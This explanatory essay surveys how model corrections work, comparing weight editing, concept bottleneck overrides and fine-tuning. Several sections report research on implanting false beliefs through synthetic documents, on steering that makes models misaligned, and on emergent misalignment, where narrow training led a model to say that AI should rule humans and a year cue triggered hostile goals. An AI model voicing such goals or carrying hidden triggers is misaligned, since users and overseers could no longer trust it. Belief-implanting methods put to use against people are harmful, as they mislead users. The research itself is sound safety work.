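# Does building in structured representations make model behavior easier to correct?

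## What is a structured representation, and what does it mean to correct a model?

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts millions or billions of these weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. In most networks, nobody decides beforehand what any unit represents. In a structured representation, the designers or the training procedure assigns particular jobs to particular parts of the model, such as one unit for "has wings", one vector for each object in a picture, or a table outside the network for facts. Researchers build such models partly to improve generalization and partly in the hope that they will be easier to correct. If an error lies in a known part of the model, a person could fix that part and leave the rest alone.

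A structured model is any network with parts of this sort. A dense model is an ordinary network whose units have no assigned meaning and usually all take part in every computation. The two differ in degree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from models where a person can follow how all the variables interact to models with a single light constraint, such as a rule that the output may only rise as a certain input rises.

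### How a dense model stores information

Each unit in a layer takes a value for a given input, called its activation. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a 1,000-dimensional space. Researchers describe what the arrow encodes in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "the text is in French" or "mentions a dog". In large language models, a feature rarely seems to have its own unit, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. On the paper's account, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space, and the layer's activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength.

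A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

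When features overlap, a later layer that reads one of them gets the feature's own signal plus cross-talk, which is the sum of all the other active features, each multiplied by its overlap with the direction being read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines superposition by two conditions: the directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet both conditions if the features rarely occur together. When only one feature is active, the cross-talk on the other two is negative, and a unit that sets negative values to zero removes it. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as when none are active.

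When *d* features of equal length share *m* dimensions, the worst pair must overlap by at least √((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.03, but cross-talk grows when many features are active at once. If a hundred of the other 9,999 features are active at full strength with random signs, the typical cross-talk on a given feature is about 0.3 even in the best possible packing, against a signal of 1.

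Turning down a polysemantic unit to weaken one feature also weakens everything else the unit responds to. Adjusting the feature's direction is more exact, but it also changes any reading that overlaps with that direction. A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features whose directions are at right angles and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each unit then responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles, so a change along one does not affect the other.

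### Kinds of built-in structure

The most direct kind of structure is a layer of named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts values for concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then uses those values to make its final prediction. Information can bypass the concepts' stated meanings in two ways. Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond its stated meaning. For example, the difference between wing-colour scores of 0.79 and 0.83 might encode something about the species. A residual channel is a path with no assigned meaning that lets information go around the named concepts. Designers may add one when their list of concepts is too short to support good predictions.

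Unlike concepts, which separate properties, slots separate objects. A slot is one of several interchangeable vectors, each of which should hold one object in the scene. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses fruit to explain why slots are needed. If a network has units for colours and units for shapes, a red apple beside a green pear switches on the units for red, green, apple and pear, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. The pattern doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape, so nobody could edit it to recolour the apple alone. With slots, red should be stored with the apple and green with the pear.

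Other designs use symbols and explicit rules for part of the work. Greff and colleagues describe a common hybrid in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and a conventional reasoning program then processes them. If a rule is wrong, a person can read and rewrite it.

An external fact store keeps facts, or corrections to facts, in a database or separate memory that the network reads as it runs. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) attaches such a memory to a language model without changing the model's weights. Adding a new fact also adds a rule that retracts the old one. Deleting the entry later removes both the fact and its rule, which returns the store to exactly its previous state.

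Structure can also come from how a network's units are connected. Training can force most weights to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others and a person can trace which units affect which. Training can also confine a topic or skill to a separate module. These parts may not start out labeled, so someone still has to find out what each one does.

### Kinds of correction

A correction is any deliberate change meant to fix one unwanted behavior and leave the rest alone. The mildest kind is the concept override, in which a person replaces the concept value the model predicted for one input with the right value, and the model recomputes its answer. An override requires the model to have a named concept, and it applies only to that input.

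A weight edit is a small, targeted change to a trained model's parameters that is meant to hold for all later inputs. Some algorithms can compute such an edit for a single fact in transformers, the standard design for language models.

Steering adds to or suppresses a direction in a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters, so the effect lasts only while the steering is applied. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered language models with emergent misalignment, meaning the models had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Steering single features brought these models back to nearly their original rate of bad answers. Steering also had the reverse effect, making well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

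Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behavior, is by far the most common way to correct a model and also the least precise. It can change every weight, but it can also be restricted to a few units, so the line between fine-tuning and weight editing is not sharp. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) identified the 3 percent of units in certain layers that best predicted sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and trained only those. On two Gemma-2 models, this matched or beat the best earlier methods on four benchmarks. They say they restricted the training because broad fine-tuning can have unwanted side effects.

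### Four tests of a good correction

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of changing a model's answer about who is president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The edited model should give the new answer to the original question and to rephrasings of it, such as "Who currently holds the office of President of the United States?" It should still name Emmanuel Macron as president of France.

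Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put this formally. Around each correction lies a scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change with it. Inside the scope the corrected model should return the new answer; outside it, whatever the old model returned. From this come the first three tests:

- The correction takes effect. The measure is the share of corrected inputs on which the model now gives the intended answer.
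- It transfers to the other cases it should fix. Rephrasings are the easy part. Yao and colleagues also ask about the subject under another name, ask the question in reverse, and ask for facts that follow from the new one in a single step.
- It does not spill over. The measure is how often answers outside the scope stay the same as before. An old mistake that survives counts as a success here, because the comparison is with the old model and not with the truth.

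The fourth test is whether the correction lasts. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers usually make one edit, measure it, and undo it before making the next, whereas a model in use has to keep its earlier corrections as it receives new ones. Later training may also erase a correction, so *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measures edits before and after a further round of fine-tuning.

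Scores on these tests depend on what counts as a success. The same work uses two sets of facts. For one, an edit succeeds only if the new answer becomes the model's most probable one. For the other, the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one, so an edit can succeed even if some third answer is more probable than both.

In practice, too, a correction can do well on some of these tests and poorly on others. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) reports that on a fact-checking task, fine-tuning a single layer did best on both effect (changing the chosen prediction) and spillover (preserving the others), but did poorly on paraphrases.

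### Why transfer and spillover are linked

A small calculation shows how the second and third tests pull against each other. Take a memory that consists of one matrix, *W*. A question arrives as a key *k*, a vector of length 1, and the memory answers with the value *Wk*. To make key *k*₁ return a new value v*, update the matrix as follows:

W′ = W + (v* − W k₁) k₁ᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. Because *k*₁ has length 1, the product k₁ᵀk₁ equals 1, and the new matrix returns exactly v* for *k*₁. Now take a second key *k*₂ whose overlap with the first, k₁ᵀk₂, is 0.3:

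W′ k₂ = W k₂ + 0.3 (v* − W k₁)

The second answer has also moved, by 0.3 times the same change, though nobody requested it. Whether this is good or bad depends on what *k*₂ stands for.

Let *k*₁ be the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and let each value be a pair of scores, one for Sydney and one for Canberra. The memory wrongly returns (1, 0), and the correction changes it to (0, 1). Suppose *k*₂ is a rephrasing, "In which city does Australia have its seat of government?", which also starts at (1, 0). If its overlap with *k*₁ is 0.3, the correction moves it 30 percent of the way, to (0.7, 0.3), and the answer is still Sydney. Suppose instead that *k*₂ asks which city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics, so that (1, 0) is right. With the same overlap, it also ends at (0.7, 0.3). The answer is still Sydney, but Sydney's lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. With an overlap of 0.6, both would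 end at (0.4, 0.6), which corrects the answer to the rephrasing but makes the Olympics answer wrong. A good correction needs a large overlap with the rephrasing and a small one with the Olympics question, and the overlap depends on the keys, not on the update rule.

Small shifts also accumulate. If a later correction at another key, unrelated to *k*₁, moves the Olympics answer by 0.3 in the same direction, the total shift is 0.6 and the answer flips, although neither correction would have flipped it alone.

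The update is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews a family of networks that keep a matrix of this sort as short-term memory and revise it as they process a sequence. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) notes the update's well-known side effect, that revising one value disturbs the values at overlapping keys. It proposes a rule under which a stored pair changes only if its key and its value both overlap with those of the pair being revised. That would protect a fact whose answer is Ottawa, but it would do less for the Olympics question, because the answer there is Sydney, the value the correction has to erase.

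Abdulla and colleagues proved the matching result for deletion, showing that removing one association moves a neighbour's value in exact proportion to the overlap of the two keys. In a memory with 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 associations, with artificial keys clustered by topic, a deletion moved the median neighbour by 1.8 percent and the most similar one by 16.1 percent on average. No neighbour's decoded answer changed, so a single deletion can disturb stored values without changing the output. They regard overlap between keys as the source of both generalization to paraphrases and collateral damage.

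*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same proportionality for a leading family of weight edits to language models, which contain many matrices. Here the overlap is measured after a rescaling that accounts for how keys vary across the model's stored knowledge. The paper also measures overlaps among 128 facts in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and finds some in every layer of every model. Most are close to zero, and larger models have cleaner patterns, which is encouraging for edits at scale. But there are odd exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlap completely, so an edit there that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's.

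Separate slots reduce the overlap to zero. In the example, the correction would then not affect the Olympics answer, but it would also not fix the rephrasing unless the rephrasing shared a slot with the original question. Separation therefore helps when the boundaries between slots match what should change together. GRACE is a method that stores corrections in a codebook beside the model and applies one when a new input is close enough to a stored key. According to *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), GRACE's distance threshold was inadequate for linking rephrased prompts to the originals. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a general trade-off between methods that answer from stored examples, which are easy to edit because each example has only local influence but often generalize poorly when inputs are complex, and deep networks, which generalize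 better but are harder to edit. The paper recommends combining the two, though it is a position paper without experiments.

### Two expectations

Those who favour structure argue that models should be designed so that people can inspect them. Rudin holds that in high-stakes uses, attaching an explanation to a black box only leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on fixed data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant gains. Her evidence comes mostly from data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past crimes, and is weaker for images and text. Greff and colleagues want representations of objects that stay self-contained when a network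 combines them, and they expect networks to learn these under the right constraints, without a separate symbolic program. They focus on generalization to new situations. Such representations would plausibly also be easier to correct, but this needs to be tested separately.

The opposing expectation is that large dense models need no special parts, because suitable data and further training can correct them, and because general methods tend to outperform specialized ones as computing power grows. Some of the better evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored alignment in an affected model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred benign samples. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) corrupted a 14-billion-parameter model with bad medical advice, then trained it briefly on corrected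 answers. This worked better than the same amount of training on ordinary chat data. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked roughly as well as corrected answers to the original ones, so the correction transferred without any structure built in for that purpose. However, both experiments repaired a broad disposition, and neither shows that training can change one fact or concept without affecting related ones.

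## How well do corrections to dense models hold?

Changing a single fact is a stricter test of a dense model than repairing a broad disposition, because nothing in the network marks where the fact is stored. Researchers have mostly tried either calculating a small weight edit or fine-tuning the model on text in which the new fact is true. A structured model has to do better than these methods.

### How a rank-one edit works

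A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer holds one vector per token, called the hidden state, and includes a feed-forward block that processes each hidden state separately. ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats the last matrix in one of these blocks as a memory of keys and values, like the matrix *W* in the Sydney example.

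Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", where the goal is to change the answer from French to English. (Darrieux was in fact French. Test sets often use false targets, so that the model can't have known the new answer beforehand.)

1. Find the layer. A procedure called causal tracing runs the model with the subject's name scrambled, then restores hidden states from a normal run one at a time and records which of them brings the right answer back. The strongest effect often comes from the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux", at a particular layer.
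2. Compute the key. The key *k* is the vector that enters the matrix at that token.
3. Compute the target value. An optimizer searches for a vector v* that makes the model answer "English" when it replaces the matrix's output at that token.
4. Solve for the weight change. Many changes to *W* would return v* for *k*. ROME picks the one that disturbs the values at other keys least.

To measure the disturbance, the method collects keys from a large sample of ordinary text as the columns of a matrix K₀, since nobody can list everything a model knows. With C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the change is

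Δ = (v* − W k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The result is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. Without C⁻¹, and with a key of length 1, it reduces to the delta rule. C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Suppose keys have two dimensions, and ordinary text uses the first a hundred times as heavily as the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let *k* = (1, 1). The delta rule would pass on half of the change to each of the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). With C⁻¹, (1, 0) receives about 1 percent of the change and (0, 1) about 99 percent. The edit therefore affects common keys less but rare keys near *k* more.

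MEMIT (2023) writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, give the formula for a single layer, where K₁ holds the new keys and V₁ their target values:

Δ = (V₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This version balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones, so it no longer hits every target exactly. AlphaEdit (2025) protects old facts further by confining the change to directions in which the protected keys have no component, so in principle their values stay the same.

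### Implied facts and neighbouring facts

These methods rarely fail on the edited question. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME and MEMIT to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The edits succeeded in 98.9 to 100 percent of cases on the original question and in 95.1 to 99.4 percent on rephrasings.

Facts implied by a correction are harder for the model to get right. If a model learns that someone new holds an office, its answer about where the office-holder was born should change too. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects and test them with multi-hop questions, which combine the edited fact with at least one other. Ye and colleagues recount that edited models mostly failed these questions in earlier studies. The usual test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as one that ends "the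 father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and checks whether the model immediately continues with the answer.

Ye and colleagues instead put the questions to edited models in an ordinary chat, where the model could reason before answering. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. The unedited models averaged between 3 and 6. After ROME edits, the averages were 55 for Llama-3.1-8B, 65 for Mistral-7B and 66 for Qwen3.5-9B. Of the Qwen model's answers, 57 percent received full marks and 24 percent received none, so the edit usually had either its full effect or no effect. In 81 percent of its correct answers, the model first recalled the edited fact and then reasoned from it to the next fact. Much of the transfer thus comes from the model's own reasoning, and more capable models showed better transfer.

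The same edits often cause errors on other facts about the same subject. When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about a different property of the subject, the models preferred the inserted answer to the correct one in 70 to 75 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 6 percent before editing. It is as if the Darrieux edit also made "English" the likely answer to a question about her occupation. The effect was much smaller for questions about the same property of a different subject, where the rate was 18 to 21 percent, compared with 10 to 16 percent before editing.

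Part of the damage comes from the high learning rate that most editors inherited for step 3, which produces target values far larger than normal hidden states. On Llama, lowering that rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the problem more than MEMIT-LTI, a method that other researchers had designed for the purpose. Ye and colleagues also give a more general reason why transfer is hard to guarantee. An edit specifies the answer to one sentence, and countless possible models would give that answer but differ in their other answers. Which one the edit produces depends on the method and the model, in ways nobody yet understands well.

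### Negated questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether the word "not" changes what edited models output. They applied nine recent editing methods to four datasets, making 2,000 edits on each in batches of 100. For example, an edit stated either that Darrieux's mother language is English or that it is not, and they then asked the model to complete both versions of the sentence. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3-8B. The middle four columns show the percentage of prompts that the model completed with exactly the edit target, such as "English".

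| Editor and dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| AlphaEdit, Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 17.8 |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 | 6.8 |
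| MEMIT, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| AlphaEdit, Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 | 44.6 |

The number should be high when the edit and the question match, and low when only one of them contains "not", because the target is then the wrong completion. The last column averages the differences between the matching and mismatched cases, so an editor that ignored "not" would score 0 there and a perfect one would score close to 100.

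Step 2 of the procedure helps explain how an edit can succeed on the original prompt and fail on its negation. These language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next, and the edited matrix receives the same key and returns the same value. Only later processing can take the "not" into account, and the optimizer in step 3 does nothing to preserve that processing, because it is set up only to find a value that produces "English".

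Liu, Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, a positive edit followed by a negated question produced the wrong completion only 4 to 8 percent of the time. Their main table also has no row for an unedited model, so it doesn't separate harm done by editing from a general weakness with negation. *Negation Neglect* covers a related problem in ordinary training, where models fail to learn negations.

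In their second test, which avoids negation, they asked the edited model whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B produced the target answer for 93.4 percent of the Multi-CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3 percent of the corresponding statements correctly. On ZsRE, the figures were 96.5 and 48.8 percent. A model that had absorbed the new fact should usually answer the true-or-false question correctly, so the gap is good evidence that many edits attach an answer to a prompt without changing what the model treats as true.

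### Long answers and code

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of an answer and checks only whether it predicts the next token. This hides errors that would lead to further errors if the model wrote the whole answer itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that some editing methods, though not all, perform severely worse when the model generates text freely. In the chats that Ye and colleagues scored, the answers remained mostly readable, but Llama-3.1-8B's average fluency fell from 97 to 77 after ROME edits.

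Long answers are also hard to correct. *DynEdit* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit changes the model's processing at a single position, which cannot cover all the dependencies in a mathematical derivation or code. AnyEdit, which predates *DynEdit*, splits a long answer into chunks and edits a key token in each.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much better results on code. They repaired three models that kept using outdated functions from software libraries. Their method, ASTRA, takes a description of the library change and one correct program. It finds every token in that program where the model scores a wrong token above the right one, or scores the right one only slightly higher. It then solves a small system of equations for one weight change that corrects all of these tokens across four wordings of the task. Afterwards, the model has to write a program that passes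 a set of tests, without seeing the description.

Across 1,330 tasks in Python and Rust, ASTRA repairs raised the average pass rate from 20.1 to 66.7 percent, compared with 38.7 percent for AlphaEdit. On a third of the tasks, Gu and colleagues also tried a terse prompt unlike any of the four wordings. The repaired models passed 70.9 percent of the time with this prompt and 64.7 percent with the original one, while the unrepaired models did worse with the new prompt, so the repairs were not specific to one phrasing. The repairs had little effect on unrelated problems in the two larger models, where a measure of similarity to the reference solutions fell by 0.1 and 2.0 percent. It fell by 4.1 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters.

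Two of their findings also bear on whether structured models would be easier to correct. First, the neurons (units of the feed-forward blocks) that contributed most to the model's choice between the right and the wrong token were mostly different from those that an unrestricted repair would change most. The two groups shared only 15 to 20 percent of their combined members. At least in a dense model, then, finding the neurons behind a mistake is a poor guide to which ones to change. Second, when the researchers corrected the tokens one after another instead of jointly, the pass rate dropped by 34.2 points, because the tokens share neurons and each correction disturbed the earlier ones. However, every repair began from the original weights, so the experiments did not test whether separate repairs can coexist.

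### Many edits in sequence

Edits interfere severely with one another when they accumulate. Liu, Gu and colleagues made 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. With the editing method MEMIT, the final success rate was 0 percent on both of their datasets, and the model had lost nearly all its accuracy on neighbouring facts. With AlphaEdit, 86.6 percent of the ZsRE edits still succeeded, but only 4.4 percent of those from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements.

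They found that failures coincided with sharp changes in how evenly the rows of the weight matrix spread out over different directions. Their remedy, SPHERE, identifies the directions that account for most of the variation among the rows, collects them as the columns of a matrix *U*, and removes some or all of the update's component along them:

Δ′ = Δ (I − α U Uᵀ)

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When α is 1, a key that lies entirely within these main directions keeps its old value. But an edit to such a key would also have no effect, so the method still involves a tradeoff between protecting old values and making edits strong.

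Adding SPHERE to AlphaEdit raised the success rate after 15,000 edits to 90.0 percent on ZsRE and 52.9 percent on CounterFact. The edited model also kept its original performance on four general tests, such as solving mathematics problems, while the scores of models edited with other methods approached zero. But on CounterFact, the success rate on rephrasings was only 32.1 percent, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 18.1 to 5.0 percent. Qwen2.5-7B was more fragile, and the researchers stopped at 5,000 edits because every method made it worse than the unedited model after that.

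Storing corrections outside the weights avoids much of this trouble. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that retrieve stored corrections stayed robust under both single and sequential editing.

### Training on documents that state the new fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning presents a fact to a model together with its context, which is how people usually learn facts. A language model writes a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. It then writes thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and researchers fine-tune the target model on them.

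In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive instructions in the prompt. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A typical one was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

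The transfer tests used tasks in which the implanted fact mattered but the question didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents and models given persuasive prompts generally used the fact. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of the fact but failed to make the model apply it consistently.

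Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. The prompted models abandoned the fact, and only the document-trained models mostly kept to it. In a separate experiment on a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of extra thinking made little difference, and the model switched positions partway through its reasoning at most 10 percent of the time. In tests with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, plausible implanted facts also looked like real knowledge.

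The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. How likely the model found a fact before training largely predicted how well the method worked. This suggests that true corrections, which fit with the rest of what a model knows, may be easier to implant than these falsehoods.

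The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which links one subject to one object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits. But adding many more rewordings of these edits didn't help. The document method's advantage seems to come from variety. Models fine-tuned on paraphrases of a single description instead of diverse documents answered direct questions about as well, but did much worse on indirect ones. The results also held for models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with larger models adopting the facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

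In an unusual form of spillover, a model that had learned a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio might bring up the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a tag, so that the model learned to raise the subject mainly after seeing the tag. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* describes dropping the tag to make the knowledge more available during evaluations, so transfer and spillover conflict here too.

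Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Training models on documents about a single false fact had the side effect of making them distinguish less clearly between real and fictional ones, although their scores on three standard capability benchmarks barely changed.

They also trained one model on documents about many facts, putting before each document a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They wanted the model to adopt any new fact placed in the tag without further training. On simple questions about unfamiliar false facts, the model used the fact without attributing it to the prompt in 9 percent of answers before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. This version preserved most of the model's sense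 of what is real, and a user could undo the correction by deleting a line of text. However, when challenged, the model abandoned facts given in the tag more readily than facts it had learned from their own sets of documents.

### When narrow training changes behavior broadly

Spillover can reach much further than neighbouring facts. In the original demonstration of emergent misalignment, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers, including statements that AI should rule over humans, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer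 security class, so the apparent intent behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

Later work showed that such changes can be easy to reverse, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but also hard to predict. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the evil Terminator's goals, which were absent from its training examples. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this. The findings imply that people who correct a model by fine-tuning cannot rely on examples that look harmless, and need to test for spillover well beyond the subject of the correction.

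### Which tests dense corrections pass

As of late 2026, no single method for dense models does well on all four tests of a good correction.

| Method | Takes effect | Transfers | Avoids spillover | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Almost always | To rephrasings and many multi-hop questions in chat; often fails on negation | Poorly for other facts about the same subject | MEMIT collapses after thousands of edits |
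| AlphaEdit with SPHERE | Well on ZsRE, about half the time on CounterFact, after 15,000 edits | Well on ZsRE, poorly on CounterFact | General abilities survive; neighbouring facts suffer on CounterFact | Through 15,000 edits on one model, with losses |
| ASTRA | In two-thirds of code tasks | To new wordings of the task | Well on larger models | No test of accumulated repairs |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, except for absurd facts | Broadly, including indirect consequences | Partly, with safeguards | Under argument and extended reasoning |

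Structured models therefore have little room to improve on the first test, and even transfer works well in dense models that learn from varied documents or can reason before answering. Structured models could most clearly improve on dense ones by protecting related facts and letting thousands of corrections coexist. They could also be cheaper to correct, since document training needs a new fine-tuning run for each fact or set of facts, and Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating the 40,000 documents for a single fact.

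## If a model reasons through named concepts, does correcting a concept correct its answer?

Correcting a dense model takes either more training or a calculated change to its weights. Correcting a concept bottleneck model can be much easier. If a radiologist sees that the model has missed a bone spur in an X-ray, she can enter the right value for "bone spur", and the model recomputes its answer at once. Such models existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design with modern networks and studied concept overrides like the radiologist's, which earlier work had not explored.

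### From input to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck classifier applies two functions in sequence. The concept predictor *g* takes an input *x* and returns a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor *f* takes only this list and returns the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). When a person overrides concept *j*, *f* runs again with the true value cⱼ in place of ĉⱼ. The other concept values stay the same because *g* does not run again.

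Koh and colleagues built classifiers for two tasks. One graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten features that radiologists also rely on, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. Every training example came with its true concept values and its true label, and the researchers compared three ways of using them:

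- Independent training fits *g* to the concept values and, separately, fits *f* to predict labels from the true concept values. Only when the model is in use does *f* receive predicted values.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to *g*'s predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept errors. When λ is small, the network can bend the concepts toward whatever helps it predict the label. When λ is zero, nothing ties the units to the concepts, and the result is an ordinary dense network.

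Correcting a concept can improve a model's answer even if the concept doesn't cause the label. For example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but entering the true value for swelling can still make the model's arthritis grade more accurate.

### Gains from overriding

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades for all three kinds of training and 0.44 for a standard network. Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with true ones, in a fixed order worked out on separate data. After two replacements, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts replaced, the independent model did best, although it had started slightly worse than the others. That makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a replacement supplies. Replacing concepts made a joint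 model that put very little weight on them slightly worse.

Overrides also improved bird identification substantially, though a large gain took several of them. This test was fairly easy for the model because the researchers dealt with noisy attribute labels by giving every bird of a species the values that most birds of that species had. A complete list of true attributes therefore nearly identifies the species, and each override reveals part of that list. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that overriding every concept reduced the error on birds to zero. Doing the same left an error of about 29 percent on SkinCon, a set of medical skin images, and about 13 percent on artificial data in which they had hidden half of the relevant concepts.

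An expert's time is limited, so it matters which concepts she checks first. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing. The simplest rule that worked well picks the concepts the model is least certain about, which are those with predicted values closest to 0.5. On the bird data, this rule took 12 overrides to halve the error, while random choice took 43. In some realistic settings, a well-chosen order left less than a tenth as much error as a random order after the same number of overrides.

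Another rule tests both possible values of each concept and picks the concept expected to change the model's output most. It did best on the skin images, but with a smaller lead over random choice. It also runs the label predictor about twice per concept, which is worthwhile only if computation costs much less than the expert. When the expert could correct related attributes together, such as everything about wing colour, the uncertainty rule needed corrections to 7 of 28 groups to halve the error, and random choice needed 11. Pooling the budget over a batch of images, so that hard images got more overrides than easy ones, worked better than giving each image the same number.

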